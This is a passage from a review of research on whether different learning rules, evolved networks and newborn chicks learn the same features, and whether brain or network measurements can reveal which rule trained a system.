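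Their theory suggests what the extra directions contain. In a one-layer classifier, each class has a component that it shares with its group, such as "dog", and one of its own, such as "beagle". If the components are equally strong and each group has eight classes, their formulas imply that Muon's representation separates groups three times as strongly as it separates classes within a group. For a simplified Adam, the ratio is nine. Gradient descent's ratio changes during training but stays above Muon's until the error is extremely small. So two networks could learn the same categories but differ in how much closer they place a beagle to a poodle than to a cat.

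These results are compatible with those of Dragutinović and colleagues. Muon gives more weight to weaker structure, which should help a network whose features will later have to distinguish car models, but hurts when the test depends on ignoring everything except the shared rule. Muon's networks may also have transferred better because they had learned more in the same amount of training, since Ruan and colleagues note that Muon trains nearly twice as fast. Their theory still favours Muon when the optimisers are compared at equal error, but that comparison is limited to the one-layer model.

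Muon's advantage also varies between tasks. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Stupariu and Manolache, 2026) found that Muon raised accuracy on three-dimensional shapes by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points over Adam in three architectures, and that the weights and representations it produced again had higher effective rank. With a different architecture on two molecular datasets, Muon performed about as well as Adam on one and worse on the other.

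### Pictures that people bred

All these optimisers follow a gradient towards a fixed objective. Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, used neither a gradient nor a fixed objective. Each picture came from its own small network, which took each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returned that pixel's colour. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made new networks from those pictures' networks by randomly changing weights, adding units and connections, and sometimes combining two parents. The networks started small and grew over many generations, and other users could continue from any published picture.

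In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared three of the evolved networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, with networks trained by SGD to draw the same pictures. They first rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then gave that architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the colour of every pixel.

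The evolved network and the SGD network produced skulls that looked identical, but their hidden layers differed. The networks' only inputs are positions in the picture, so each hidden unit's activity is itself a picture, and the team could look at everything the networks computed. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the SGD network, the hidden layers were an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only at the output.

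Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network encodes one regularity, such as the skull's symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because properties that should vary independently affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent properties separate. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, perhaps even in large language models.

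### Changing one weight at a time

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) illustrates the distinction with the function *y* = |*x*|. One network could compute *k*[max(*x*, 0) + max(−*x*, 0)] with *k* = 1, and another *a* max(*x*, 0) + *b* max(−*x*, 0) with *a* = *b* = 1. Their outputs are identical for every *x*. But raising *k* to 1.2 makes both sides steeper, while raising *a* to 1.2 steepens only the right side and breaks the symmetry.

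Kumar and colleagues applied this test to the picture networks by varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the SGD networks usually distorted the whole picture and broke its symmetry. The team chose the published examples by eye but released the full set.

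The test measures more than the levels of sameness set out earlier. In the |*x*| example, both networks can have the same two hidden units, max(*x*, 0) and max(−*x*, 0), and differ only in how later weights combine them. A weight sweep therefore shows both what a network currently represents and how it would change.

The SGD network may have orderly features that no single unit shows. Kumar and colleagues checked this by plotting the principal components of each layer, which looked only slightly more orderly than the units. When they also varied the weights along random directions, the evolved skull stayed symmetric but the SGD skull did not. This is good evidence that the networks are organised differently, but it doesn't rule out hidden order in the SGD network, because a random direction mixes many features and a few asymmetric ones are enough to make the skull asymmetric. A linear probe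 trained to find symmetric features would be a more direct test.

### Was the learning rule responsible?

The networks differed in much more than their learning rules. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before they looked like a skull, and later generations built on it. Users also tend to like symmetrical pictures, and they had reason to prefer networks whose offspring varied in interesting ways. SGD only had to match the pixels of one finished picture. All the pixels were training data, so a network gained nothing from learning that one half of the picture predicted the other. The choice of pictures also favoured evolution, because evolution had already succeeded in producing each one.

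An older experiment by Woolley and Stanley, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, used NEAT, as Picbreeder did, but set Picbreeder images as fixed targets instead of having people choose which images to evolve. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals, which hints at fracture. This suggests that the open-ended search mattered more than the difference between evolution and gradients, and Kumar and colleagues lean towards that view.

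Wiring also matters. SGD failed to draw the skull in all three attempts on the original evolved wiring, before its conversion into layers. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) had more success with the layered version in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They kept the weights that were 0 or 1, which encode much of the evolved wiring, then randomised the other weights and retrained them with Adam. Some hidden units became symmetric, though this depended on the training settings.

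Do and colleagues also started from a densely connected network and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric features. To score the features, they changed each weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard pruning methods scored zero at the same size, while theirs scored above zero on all three Picbreeder images. The score rose with better optimisation, and Muon reached a lower training error than Adam. Losing the simplicity bias therefore doesn't always produce less orderly features. The score is rough, because a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes.

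The clearest evidence that gradient descent can learn more orderly features comes from Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*. They trained a network to draw the butterfly while a second network compressed each hidden unit's activity picture into two numbers. The main network still learned by gradient descent, using Adam, but its objective was changed to penalise pictures that compressed badly. It drew almost the same butterfly, and its hidden units became visibly more regular, with no need for human selection.

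The penalty rewards regularity, so regular pictures alone don't show that the features are more useful. Sheppard and colleagues therefore added penalties of this kind to a transformer learning division modulo 97. With weight decay, the fastest version generalised to new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps, comparing median runs.

Lehman and Stanley also tested usefulness by repeatedly training networks on part of the input, first towards a variation of the original function and then back, and measuring how much worse the networks became on the rest of the input. Hand-built networks for |*x*| and evolved picture networks forgot much less than SGD networks with the same outputs. Training new networks to copy the unified representations also reduced forgetting, which suggests that the representation itself matters, not just how the original network arose. But the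 benefit depended on variations that suited the representation, and large jumps could break it.

Nobody has yet isolated the effect of human taste. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) recreates Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the pictures, but its goal is to reproduce the conditions for discovery, not the quality of the representations. The evidence for the hypothesis in language models is also indirect. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 got both right. The study had no evolved language model for comparison, and correct answers can't show whether the procedures had merged.

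Even two unified representations of the same data can differ. Lehman and Stanley point out that between −1 and 1, |*x*| is identical to one section of a repeating triangle wave. Changing one weight might alter the slope in a network that had learned the absolute value, but the frequency in one that had learned the wave. Both networks would encode the symmetry once, and no one could tell from data in that interval which was right.

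## Do animals and artificial networks learn the same things from the same experience?

Researchers can train two artificial networks on identical data, but an animal and a network have almost never had the same experience. A typical vision network learns from more than a million labelled photographs, whereas a monkey learns without labels, by moving around and looking at things for years. If the two respond differently to a picture, the cause could be either the learning rule or the data. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* that almost all comparisons of learning in animals and machines have this problem. It also affects most comparisons of networks with recordings from the visual cortex.

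Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and their colleagues at Indiana University have tried to give animals and artificial networks the same experience. They raise newborn chicks in surroundings simple enough to simulate on a computer, then train networks on the simulation.

### Chicks and their digital twins

To control everything an animal sees, a researcher has to start when it first opens its eyes. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that young monkeys, rats and pigeons need a parent, which would then be part of what they see. Chicks can walk on their first day and need no parent. They also imprint, meaning they become attached to an object they see in their first days and try to stay near it. A researcher can therefore test recognition without rewards by showing a chick two objects and measuring which one it stays close to.

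In Justin Wood's experiments, chicks hatch in darkness, and someone wearing night-vision goggles moves each one to its own white plastic chamber, 66 cm long and 42 cm wide. Two opposite walls have screens, and the virtual object on them is the only object in the chamber. The chicks are fed grain because a heap of grain doesn't keep a fixed shape as an object does.

The digital twin is a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A virtual agent moves around in it, turning its head, and a camera on the head records the network's training images.

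### Recognising an object from new angles

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, compared networks with 35 chicks that Wood had raised for an earlier study. Each chick spent its first week with one object, which rocked back and forth through 60°. In the second week, tests showed this object on one screen, from the familiar range of angles or from one of 11 new ranges, and an unfamiliar object on the opposite screen. The unfamiliar object always appeared at the angle the chick was used to. On most trials, its image was therefore closer, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen in the first week than the familiar object's image was, so a chick that merely matched images would have gone to the wrong screen. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) report in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep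 neural networks* that the chicks instead scored 79% on the familiar angles and 69% on the new ones, where chance is 50%.

The first networks shared an 18-layer convolutional architecture and learned without labels, each using one of five objectives. Two objectives rewarded accurate reconstruction of each image. The other three rewarded similar representations for altered copies of the same image, such as a blurred copy and a recoloured one. Each network trained on 10,000 simulated views and then received a linear probe. The probe learned to distinguish the two objects using views from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, and was tested on the twelfth. Scores ranged from 68.5% for a variational autoencoder, one of the reconstruction methods, to 82.6% for SimCLR, which compares altered copies.

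The untrained baselines show that much of this performance can come from the architecture. All figures in the table are for convolutional networks. The temporal objective, explained below, uses the order of the images.

| Layers | Objective | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Temporal | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 | SimCLR | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 | SimCLR | 76.1% | 80.3% |

A 34-layer network with random weights had learned nothing from the chamber, yet with the help of a probe it scored higher than the chicks on new angles. The smaller networks are better evidence of learning because they started near chance.

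Pandey and colleagues also varied how the network assigns credit. GreedyInfoMax divides a network into modules, each with its own objective and no error signals passing between them. It also learned to recognise the object from new angles about as well as the chicks did, so this ability doesn't require backpropagation through the whole network. But the GreedyInfoMax networks trained on 80,000 images instead of 10,000, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule. It also didn't test anything like a Hebbian rule, since each module still learned by gradient descent.

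### Learning from the order of images

Chicks seem to rely on timing to learn to recognise objects. In earlier experiments, they failed to develop normal object recognition if the object moved too fast or changed abruptly. The team therefore built networks with a temporal objective, which trains them to represent images similarly if they occur within about 300 milliseconds of each other and differently otherwise. This objective resembles the one in the idealised proof by Huh and colleagues.

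Both convolutional networks and transformers learned the task this way. Pandey and colleagues then checked whether the networks did worse at the same angles as the chicks. They correlated each network's 12 scores, and each individual chick's, with the chicks' average scores. The scores of every type of temporal network except the smallest transformer matched the average at least as closely as a typical chick's did.

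This is better evidence than a similar overall score, but it consists of only 12 numbers, and some angles may be difficult for almost any visual system. For example, an end-on view hides most of an object's shape. Two learners with quite different features could therefore make the same mistakes.

### Why the match is weak evidence of shared features

The chicks and the networks took slightly different tests. The probe trained on labeled images of both objects from 11 ranges of angles, while a chick had seen only one object, from a single range, before the tests began. When the probe trained on only one range, the networks still beat chance, though by less. The team also devised a test without labels, in which a decoder learned to reconstruct the training images from the network's features. The decoder then reconstructed the imprinted object better than the new one for the temporal convolutional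 network and for three of the four transformers.

A chick's score also doesn't measure accuracy, because the chick may recognise its object and still approach the other one to look at it.

More worryingly, the networks' scores hardly depended on the matched experience. Pandey and colleagues trained 11 types of network on video from head cameras worn by adults in ordinary surroundings, then gave them the chicks' test. Seven types did better than the same types trained in the virtual chamber, two did worse, and two did about the same. One object in a white room therefore provides enough data to learn useful features. But if networks with very different experience do equally well, a good score is weak evidence that the chick and the network learned the same thing from the chamber.

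The networks' experience did not fully match the chicks' either. The simulated images were only 64 pixels square and left out the chick's view of its own body and anything it heard or touched. The agent followed a programmed routine, while a chick chooses where to go and what to look at. The team estimates that a chick takes in about 3 million images in its first week, while a network received at most 80,000, though it went through them 100 times.

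This evidence concerns only behaviour, the weakest level at which two learners can be the same. A chick and a network could both succeed by using different small parts of the object, each of which looks similar from many angles. Pandey and colleagues say they don't know how far the algorithms are equivalent.

### Line drawings

A shared failure can be more informative than a shared success, especially if other learners succeed. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, Wood and Wood (2024) raised some chicks with ordinary virtual objects and others with line drawings of the same objects, without coloured or shaded surfaces. They then tested each chick with the kind of object it had grown up with. The table shows how many chicks individually scored above chance.

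| Experiment | With surfaces | Line drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Solid object, rocking through 60° | 11 of 11 | 4 of 12 |
| Solid object, turning through 360° | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Flat red shapes | 8 of 12 | 1 of 10 |

In the first two experiments, the chicks imprinted less strongly on the line drawings, so a weaker preference might have lowered their scores. The third experiment removed that difference by making the colours the same, and the chicks raised with line drawings still failed. Wood and Wood note that a chick with no preference may still be able to tell the objects apart.

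Pandey, Wood and Wood (2024), in *Common Visual Learning Constraints in Transformers and Newborn Brains*, tested the digital twins. Transformers with the temporal objective behaved like the chicks, learning from ordinary objects but not from line drawings, whereas convolutional networks with the same objective learned from both.

This result is the best evidence for the team's conclusion that transformers can be accurate models of visual learning, but it depends heavily on architecture. Both kinds of network had the same objective and experience and learned by gradient descent, yet only the transformers failed where the chicks did. If the team had tested only convolutional networks, the mismatch could easily have been attributed to a difference between the brain's learning rule and gradient descent.

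### When the network has to act

The networks did much worse when they had to control a body. Pak and colleagues put 312 artificial agents in virtual copies of the chambers and trained them by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to increase a reward. All the chicks imprinted, but only 37% of the agents did. 87% of the chicks recognised the object from new angles, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents tended to choose the wrong object, whose image was closer to what they had seen in training. But Pak and colleagues rewarded the agents for novelty, which is an odd way to model an animal that stays close to what it knows.

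In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) fixed this by making the reward proportional to how much of the agent's view the familiar object filled. They also used a harder task, with data from another experiment on 35 chicks. Each chick spent five days with one object rotating in front of one background picture, then had to recognise the object against other backgrounds and from other angles. The chicks performed well above chance in every combination, even when the new object appeared on the familiar background.

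Nearly all the agents learned to approach the familiar object, but none recognised it reliably on a new background. Larger networks didn't help, nor did recurrent connections or ten times as much training. Agents also failed when the team gave them existing vision networks trained on large collections of images, including Segment Anything, a model built to separate objects from their surroundings.

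During training, the object and the background always appeared together, so an agent could earn as much reward by approaching the background as by approaching the object. Chicks probably avoid this misleading cue by using motion, since the object turns while the background stays still. Garimella and colleagues tried and failed to imitate this with a filter that responds only to changes in the image. Such a filter isolates the object only while the agent keeps still.

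Some components of the pretrained networks did separate the object from the background, so the failure doesn't show that the networks lacked the right features. The team suspects that the agents failed to learn which features to use. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether two systems have learned similar features.

### Colour, shape and the experimenter's choices

The networks' success also depended on the researchers' choices. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) started from Wood's finding that chicks raised with a single object come to recognise shapes. They trained temporal transformers on 80,000 simulated views of the chicks' chamber, then compared the networks' representations of 16 new objects, made by combining four shapes with four colours. Untrained networks grouped the objects by colour, but after training, all but the smallest transformer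 grouped them by shape.

This depended on how the agent moved. Shuffling the images prevented the change, and removing head movements or letting the agent jump between places mostly left the networks only partly sensitive to shape. Convolutional networks again needed less, and learned shape in every condition except the shuffled one. GreedyInfoMax failed, but it also lacked the temporal objective, so its failure can't be attributed to the absence of full backpropagation.

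The training procedure also altered the images at random, for example by changing their colours or turning them grey. When the team tested the alterations one at a time, on video from adults, only those two produced shape-based representations. Without any alterations, the networks kept grouping objects by colour. This is expected, because a network trained to represent differently coloured versions of a scene as similar learns to ignore colour.

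The team then replaced the alterations with an artificial retina that kept colour only near the centre of the image. In the simplest version, networks learned shape when the coloured region was small and colour when it was large. With a more realistic retina, networks also learned shape when the coloured region was larger. The retina is a more natural source for the preference for shape than the alterations were, but it was modelled on a human's, not a chick's. As with whitening, processing the data before learning starts can determine which features a network learns.

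### What chicks have before they see anything

A network starts with random weights, but a chick hatches with an organised visual system, part of which it may have learned before hatching. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained temporal transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated retinal waves, using settings based on recordings from chicks. The early layers became sensitive to the angles of lines and the later layers to shapes, and units in the later layers responded to larger areas of the image. None of this happened when they scrambled the order of the waves.

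They conclude that genes need not have a central role in organising the visual system. The experiment shows that activity before birth could be enough, at least for a transformer, but not that brains develop this way. The team compared the networks with general features of newborn visual systems and did not measure chick brains. If retinal waves do organise a chick's vision, the networks in the earlier studies also missed an important part of its experience.

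Chicks appear to have inborn tendencies as well. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* describes research that found many weak biases in newborn animals, such as preferences for certain sounds, movements and colours. A preprint by Wood, Ullman and colleagues, discussed in the forum post *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, reports that newborn chicks continue to expect hidden objects to exist (object permanence) despite evidence against it. A network that simply fitted its experience should give up that expectation if the evidence consistently contradicted it. If the finding holds, a chick and such a network would learn different things from the same experience.

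The group's view has changed as the simulations have improved. Wood originally concluded that the machinery for recognising objects from any angle is present in the newborn brain. Pandey and colleagues withdrew that conclusion and proposed that newborns instead have an inborn general ability to learn from sequences. In a March 2026 talk, *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, Samantha Wood argued that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge from combining flexible, general networks with specialised bodies.

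### Video from a child's point of view

Orhan and Lake trained networks on video from cameras worn by young children. As Yuan discusses in *Beyond learnability*, these networks learned sophisticated visual representations without built-in biases. The videos are much closer to human experience than a white box with one object in it, and the result shows that a child's surroundings contain enough information for a network to learn from.

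Videos of children's experience are less useful for comparing learners. A camera records only part of a child's life, and the child has usually been learning for months before the first recording. Garimella and colleagues also criticize this approach for leaving out critical experience from the first months or years. Researchers cannot raise another child who sees only line drawings to test whether that child fails where a network does.

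Even a complete recording would differ from what the child saw, because young infants see blurred images with little colour, while a camera records sharp, colourful ones. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) imitated this development by training networks on video that went from grey to coloured and from blurred to sharp, with the frames in their natural order. These networks recognised objects more robustly. Networks given this training as a first stage before standard training, including on video from infants' head cameras, also recognised objects and judged depth better than networks given standard training alone.

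## Can measurements of a brain or a network reveal which rule trained it?

If every learning rule left a network with exactly the same weights and activity, no measurement could show which rule had trained it. So if a measurement does identify the rule, the networks must differ in some way, though they may still have learned the same features. For example, one rule might produce larger weights than another, or learn the features in a different order.

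### Identifying the rule from a record of training

Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, trained 1,056 networks, each with one of four rules. Two of the rules were forms of ordinary gradient descent, Adam and SGD with momentum (which follows a running average of past gradients). The other two, feedback alignment and information alignment, both send errors back through separate weights, but only information alignment adjusts those weights during training. The networks also varied in architecture, batch size and task. Some learned to label photographs, some learned from unlabelled photographs, and others learned to recognise sounds.

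At 21 points during training, the team recorded summary statistics for each layer, such as the median weight and the overall size of the activities. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to identify the learning rule from these records. It was right more than 99% of the time, compared with about 55% for a linear classifier and 25% for chance. The random forest did nearly as well on architectures absent from its training data. Differences in the networks' accuracy don't explain its success, because it easily separated SGD with momentum from information alignment, and networks trained with these two rules were about equally accurate on ImageNet.

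Much of the information that identified the learning rule was in how the measurements changed during training. When the team replaced each record with its average over training, both classifiers got worse, although the random forest got only slightly worse if it had the weights. Measurements spread widely over training identified the rule better than the same number taken close together, and a classifier trained on data from one third of the training period did worse on data from the other thirds.

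None of these tests relied only on fully trained networks. Nayebi and colleagues cite earlier work by Kunin, Nayebi and others on the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area. That work found that the average responses of IT neurons in adult macaques weren't enough to tell many kinds of learning rule apart, even with the architecture fixed.

The 99% figure is also weak evidence that the rules learn different features. If one rule made every activity ten times larger than another, that alone would identify it, even if both networks had learned the same features. The team also left out purely Hebbian rules, which readily fail to train deep networks of this kind. The result does show that even rules fairly similar to backpropagation can be told apart by measurements taken during training.

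To find out what might work in a real brain, the team added noise to the measurements and reduced the number of units, this time comparing only feedback alignment with information alignment. With a few hundred units and heavy noise, they could still identify the rule from activities 82% of the time, but from weights only 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. They therefore recommend recording several hundred neurons at widely spaced times while an animal learns.

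### Why almost any rule can look Hebbian

A researcher could also compare observed changes in connections with those a particular rule predicts, without training a classifier. *Emergence of Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Non-Local Learners* (Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin, 2025) showed how this comparison can mislead.

Let *x* be the input to a layer, *W* its weights and *h* = *Wx* its output before any nonlinearity. Suppose the weights change by

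Δ*W* = *g* − γ*W*,

where *g* is the change due to the learning rule, whatever that rule is, and γ*W* is weight decay. Once the weights have settled, the average change is zero, so the average of *g* must equal γ*W*. The average Hebbian change is the average of *hx*ᵀ. To compare the two, multiply their matching entries and add up the products:

Σ γ*W*ᵢⱼ × average(*h*ᵢ*x*ⱼ) = γ × average(|*h*|²).

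The equality holds because summing *W*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ over *j* gives *h*ᵢ. The right-hand side is positive unless the layer is silent, so on average the learning rule's changes point partly in the Hebbian direction. Decay pulls the weights towards zero, so a rule that keeps them steady has to push them away from zero, as Hebbian learning does.

The resemblance can be strong. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels, the covariance matrix was [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Suppose some rule has settled at the weights (1, 0). Its average push then points along (1, 0), while the average Hebbian change points along (2, 1). The cosine between these directions is 0.89, where 1 means the same direction. With these data, any other non-zero steady state would give a cosine of at least 0.87. Real updates vary from batch to batch, which can hide the average push. Stronger decay makes that push larger and easier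 to detect.

Koplow and colleagues measured the cosine in a small network that learned to imitate another network's outputs, and in a small transformer. They included a random rule, whose updates came from an untrained network and couldn't produce any learning. They chose the sign of each random update to move the overall size of the weights towards a fixed target.

| Rule | Small network, no decay | Small network, strong decay | Transformer, no decay | Transformer, strong decay |
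|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | −0.10 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random updates | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Even the random rule reached 0.50 in the small network, but it reached only 0.09 in the transformer, so the resemblance can be slight. Noise has the opposite effect to decay. It spreads the weights outwards, so the gradient has to pull them back, which makes the updates look anti-Hebbian. In larger networks, stronger decay also made some layers look more anti-Hebbian, which the team can't yet explain.

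Gradient-based training can produce updates that look Hebbian, but when Koplow and colleagues trained networks with Oja's rule and other Hebbian rules, the average alignment between the updates and the loss gradient approached zero. Hebbian-looking changes are therefore weak evidence for a Hebbian rule, whereas changes that followed the gradient of some error would be hard to explain without error signals.

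The argument applies only after learning has settled, and only to *g*. Decay cancels *g* on average, so the total change in each connection would show no average trend. The argument also doesn't readily explain experiments in which researchers make two neurons fire together and then find that the connection has strengthened. It gives more reason for caution about changes that researchers observe but don't cause, and Koplow and colleagues note that much of the evidence for Hebbian learning is of that kind.

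### Searching for gradients in the brain

Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, looked for the gradients themselves in brain recordings of people viewing photographs. Some recordings came from functional MRI (fMRI), which shows where the brain is active, and others from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which shows when. The team gave the same photographs to DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels, and computed its activations and backpropagated gradients for each one. They then tested how well linear combinations of the activations, or of the gradients, predicted the brain responses.

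The gradients predicted brain activity, and adding them to the model's activities improved the predictions, mainly in later visual areas. Seven other vision models gave similar results. But the timing didn't fit backpropagation. A backward pass starts at the last layer, so gradients from deep layers should match the brain before those from early layers. Instead, the gradients from all layers matched best at the same moment as the final layer's activities. The locations didn't fit either. Early visual areas matched gradients from deep layers best, and later areas matched gradients from shallower ones. The activities had shown the expected order in both time and space.

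This counts against the brain running a backward pass like DINOv3's, but a brain with a different objective would have different gradients. The people in the study were also only viewing pictures and may not have been learning much. The successful predictions are also weak evidence for backpropagation, because a gradient depends on the picture and can help predict the response to it even if the brain contains no such teaching signal. Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks may represent similar things but probably learn them by different mechanisms.

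### Four rules and the visual cortex

Most comparisons between networks and brains use only networks that have finished training. If one rule produces features much more like the brain's than the others do, that rule might be closer to the one the brain uses. Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher in Switzerland, tested this in a series of papers in 2026 and corrected the conclusions several times.

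*Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) used RSA to compare the small image networks described earlier, four trained with different rules and one untrained, with fMRI recordings from three people who had seen 720 photographs. In the results reported in April, the untrained network was most similar to V1 (0.076), followed by spike timing (0.064), predictive coding (0.056), backpropagation (0.034) and feedback alignment (0.012).

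The untrained baseline suggested that the architecture supplies the similarity and training removes it. Without that baseline, this ranking would have suggested that local rules teach a network to see more as the brain does. In May, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* seemed to confirm what the baseline suggested. After one pass through the training images, networks trained with backpropagation had lost 90% of their similarity to V1, compared with 25% for predictive coding and 31% for spike timing. Leutenegger's explanation was that backpropagation's precise error signals reshape the early layers more than local rules do.

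In August, Leutenegger reported that a software defect had produced the difference. The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity using its mean and spread. After training, a network should use stored values of the mean and spread. In the predictive coding and spike timing networks, the defect made the software recalculate them for every batch of test pictures, which removed the drift in activity that the study was meant to measure. The table gives the similarity to V1 before and after the repair. It uses a later version of the analysis, which gave lower scores than April's.

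| Network | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Spike timing | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| Predictive coding | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| Backpropagation | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Feedback alignment | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Predictive coding now lost more similarity during training than backpropagation did (0.040 against 0.031). But this wasn't a fair test of predictive coding either, because its first-layer filters moved by only about 2% of their initial size over 40 passes, and its third layer didn't learn at all. Such small filter changes are unlikely to explain the drop in similarity. Leutenegger suspects that the stored normalisation values caused it, though no experiment has tested this.

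### The untrained network's advantage

The untrained network was still ahead after the repair. But the trained networks had learned from images 32 pixels wide, while the comparison with the brain used images 224 pixels wide. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) found that the untrained network's lead over backpropagation was 0.030 at 224 pixels but disappeared at 32.

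The same paper tested a baseline that described each photograph only by its average brightness. The baseline's similarity to V1 was 0.054, about the same as the untrained network's 0.053. A high rank in this comparison therefore didn't require anything one would normally call a visual feature.

By November, the lead also turned out to depend on how the analysis normalised the responses. fMRI divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and some voxels respond more strongly than others to every picture. Suppose two pictures change the activity of three voxels by (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) relative to their averages. These changes are exact opposites, so their correlation is −1. If the voxels' average responses are (10, 0, −10), the full patterns are (11, −1, −10) and (9, 1, −10), and their correlation is 0.985 because the averages they share are much larger than the differences between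 the pictures.

When the analysis leaves the average profile in, the distances between pictures mostly reflect how strongly each one activates the region as a whole, which in V1 depends on contrast. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) found that overall response strength also dominated the distances in the untrained network more than those in the trained one. Removing the average profile from the brain data cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In a second data set, from eight people, the untrained network led in none of 28 analyses with the usual normalisation, but leaving the profile in gave it a lead of 0.116 in one of them. The effect of image size wasn't robust either, and almost disappeared when Leutenegger standardised the activity of each unit in the networks.

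The result was different when Leutenegger used a linear model to predict each voxel's response from the networks' features. The network trained with backpropagation predicted responses better than the untrained network in both data sets, and better than the networks trained with the other three rules in the original data. But the networks trained with the other rules had learned the image task less well, and a baseline containing only local brightness and contrast beat every network, so these results are not evidence that V1 learns by backpropagation.

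The most stable effect of training was in the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects. There, the network trained with backpropagation scored higher than the untrained network in all 36 variants of the analysis of the original data, though the difference was clearly above zero in only 20. The four trained networks didn't differ reliably from one another in that region. Including an untrained network therefore helped to detect an effect of learning, but not to identify the rule.

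### Learning through time

A fairer comparison would match the networks' accuracy. *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?* (Liu, Yang and Cueva, 2025) did this with recurrent networks and recordings from monkeys. Researchers usually train such networks with backpropagation through time (BPTT), which works backwards through every past state. The alternative, e-prop, leaves out the parts of the gradient that depend on information that a real synapse couldn't access. Each connection keeps a fading trace of recent activity at its two ends and changes when a top-down signal arrives.

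The team measured Procrustes distance, the difference that remains between two sets of activity patterns after the best rotation and rescaling. The table shows results for a reaching task on which the trained networks reached about the same accuracy. Each row uses a different size of starting weights, given as a multiple of the usual size.

| Size of starting weights | BPTT | e-prop | Untrained |
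|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.565 |
| 0.5 | 0.423 | 0.437 | 0.529 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 0.407 | 0.467 |
| 1.5 | 0.428 | 0.432 | 0.508 |

Training brought both kinds of network closer to the monkeys' neurons. The two rules' results never differed by more than 0.014, whereas changing the starting weights shifted the BPTT result by up to 0.063. An untrained network with the usual starting weights nearly matched a trained one that started from zero, so a baseline is useful only if it starts from the same weights as the trained network.

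None of the differences between the rules was statistically significant, but the team used only four random seeds, and e-prop was never closer to the neurons than BPTT. The gap was larger in a third set of recordings, where the distance was 0.442 for e-prop and 0.395 for BPTT. E-prop may therefore match the neurons slightly less well than BPTT.

Two learning rules that make nearly the same weight changes should produce similar networks. In *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026), e-prop's updates to the recurrent weights had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the exact gradient. This was one spiking network on one task, and the approximation may be worse elsewhere. But when two rules agree this closely at every step, recordings of the finished network are unlikely to reveal which one trained it.

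Other rules did leave a detectable difference. Liu and colleagues also tried evolutionary search and node perturbation, which disturbs units at random and adjusts the weights according to the effect on the error. At equal accuracy, both produced activity less similar to the monkeys' than BPTT or e-prop did.

### What a match with the brain can show

A close match between a network and the brain doesn't identify the brain's learning rule, because very different rules can improve the match. Passi (2025) trained a vision network in which each layer learned to keep the main directions of variation in natural images, much as Sanger's rule does. This training strongly improved the network's predictions of fMRI responses in the visual cortex without using labels or backpropagation.

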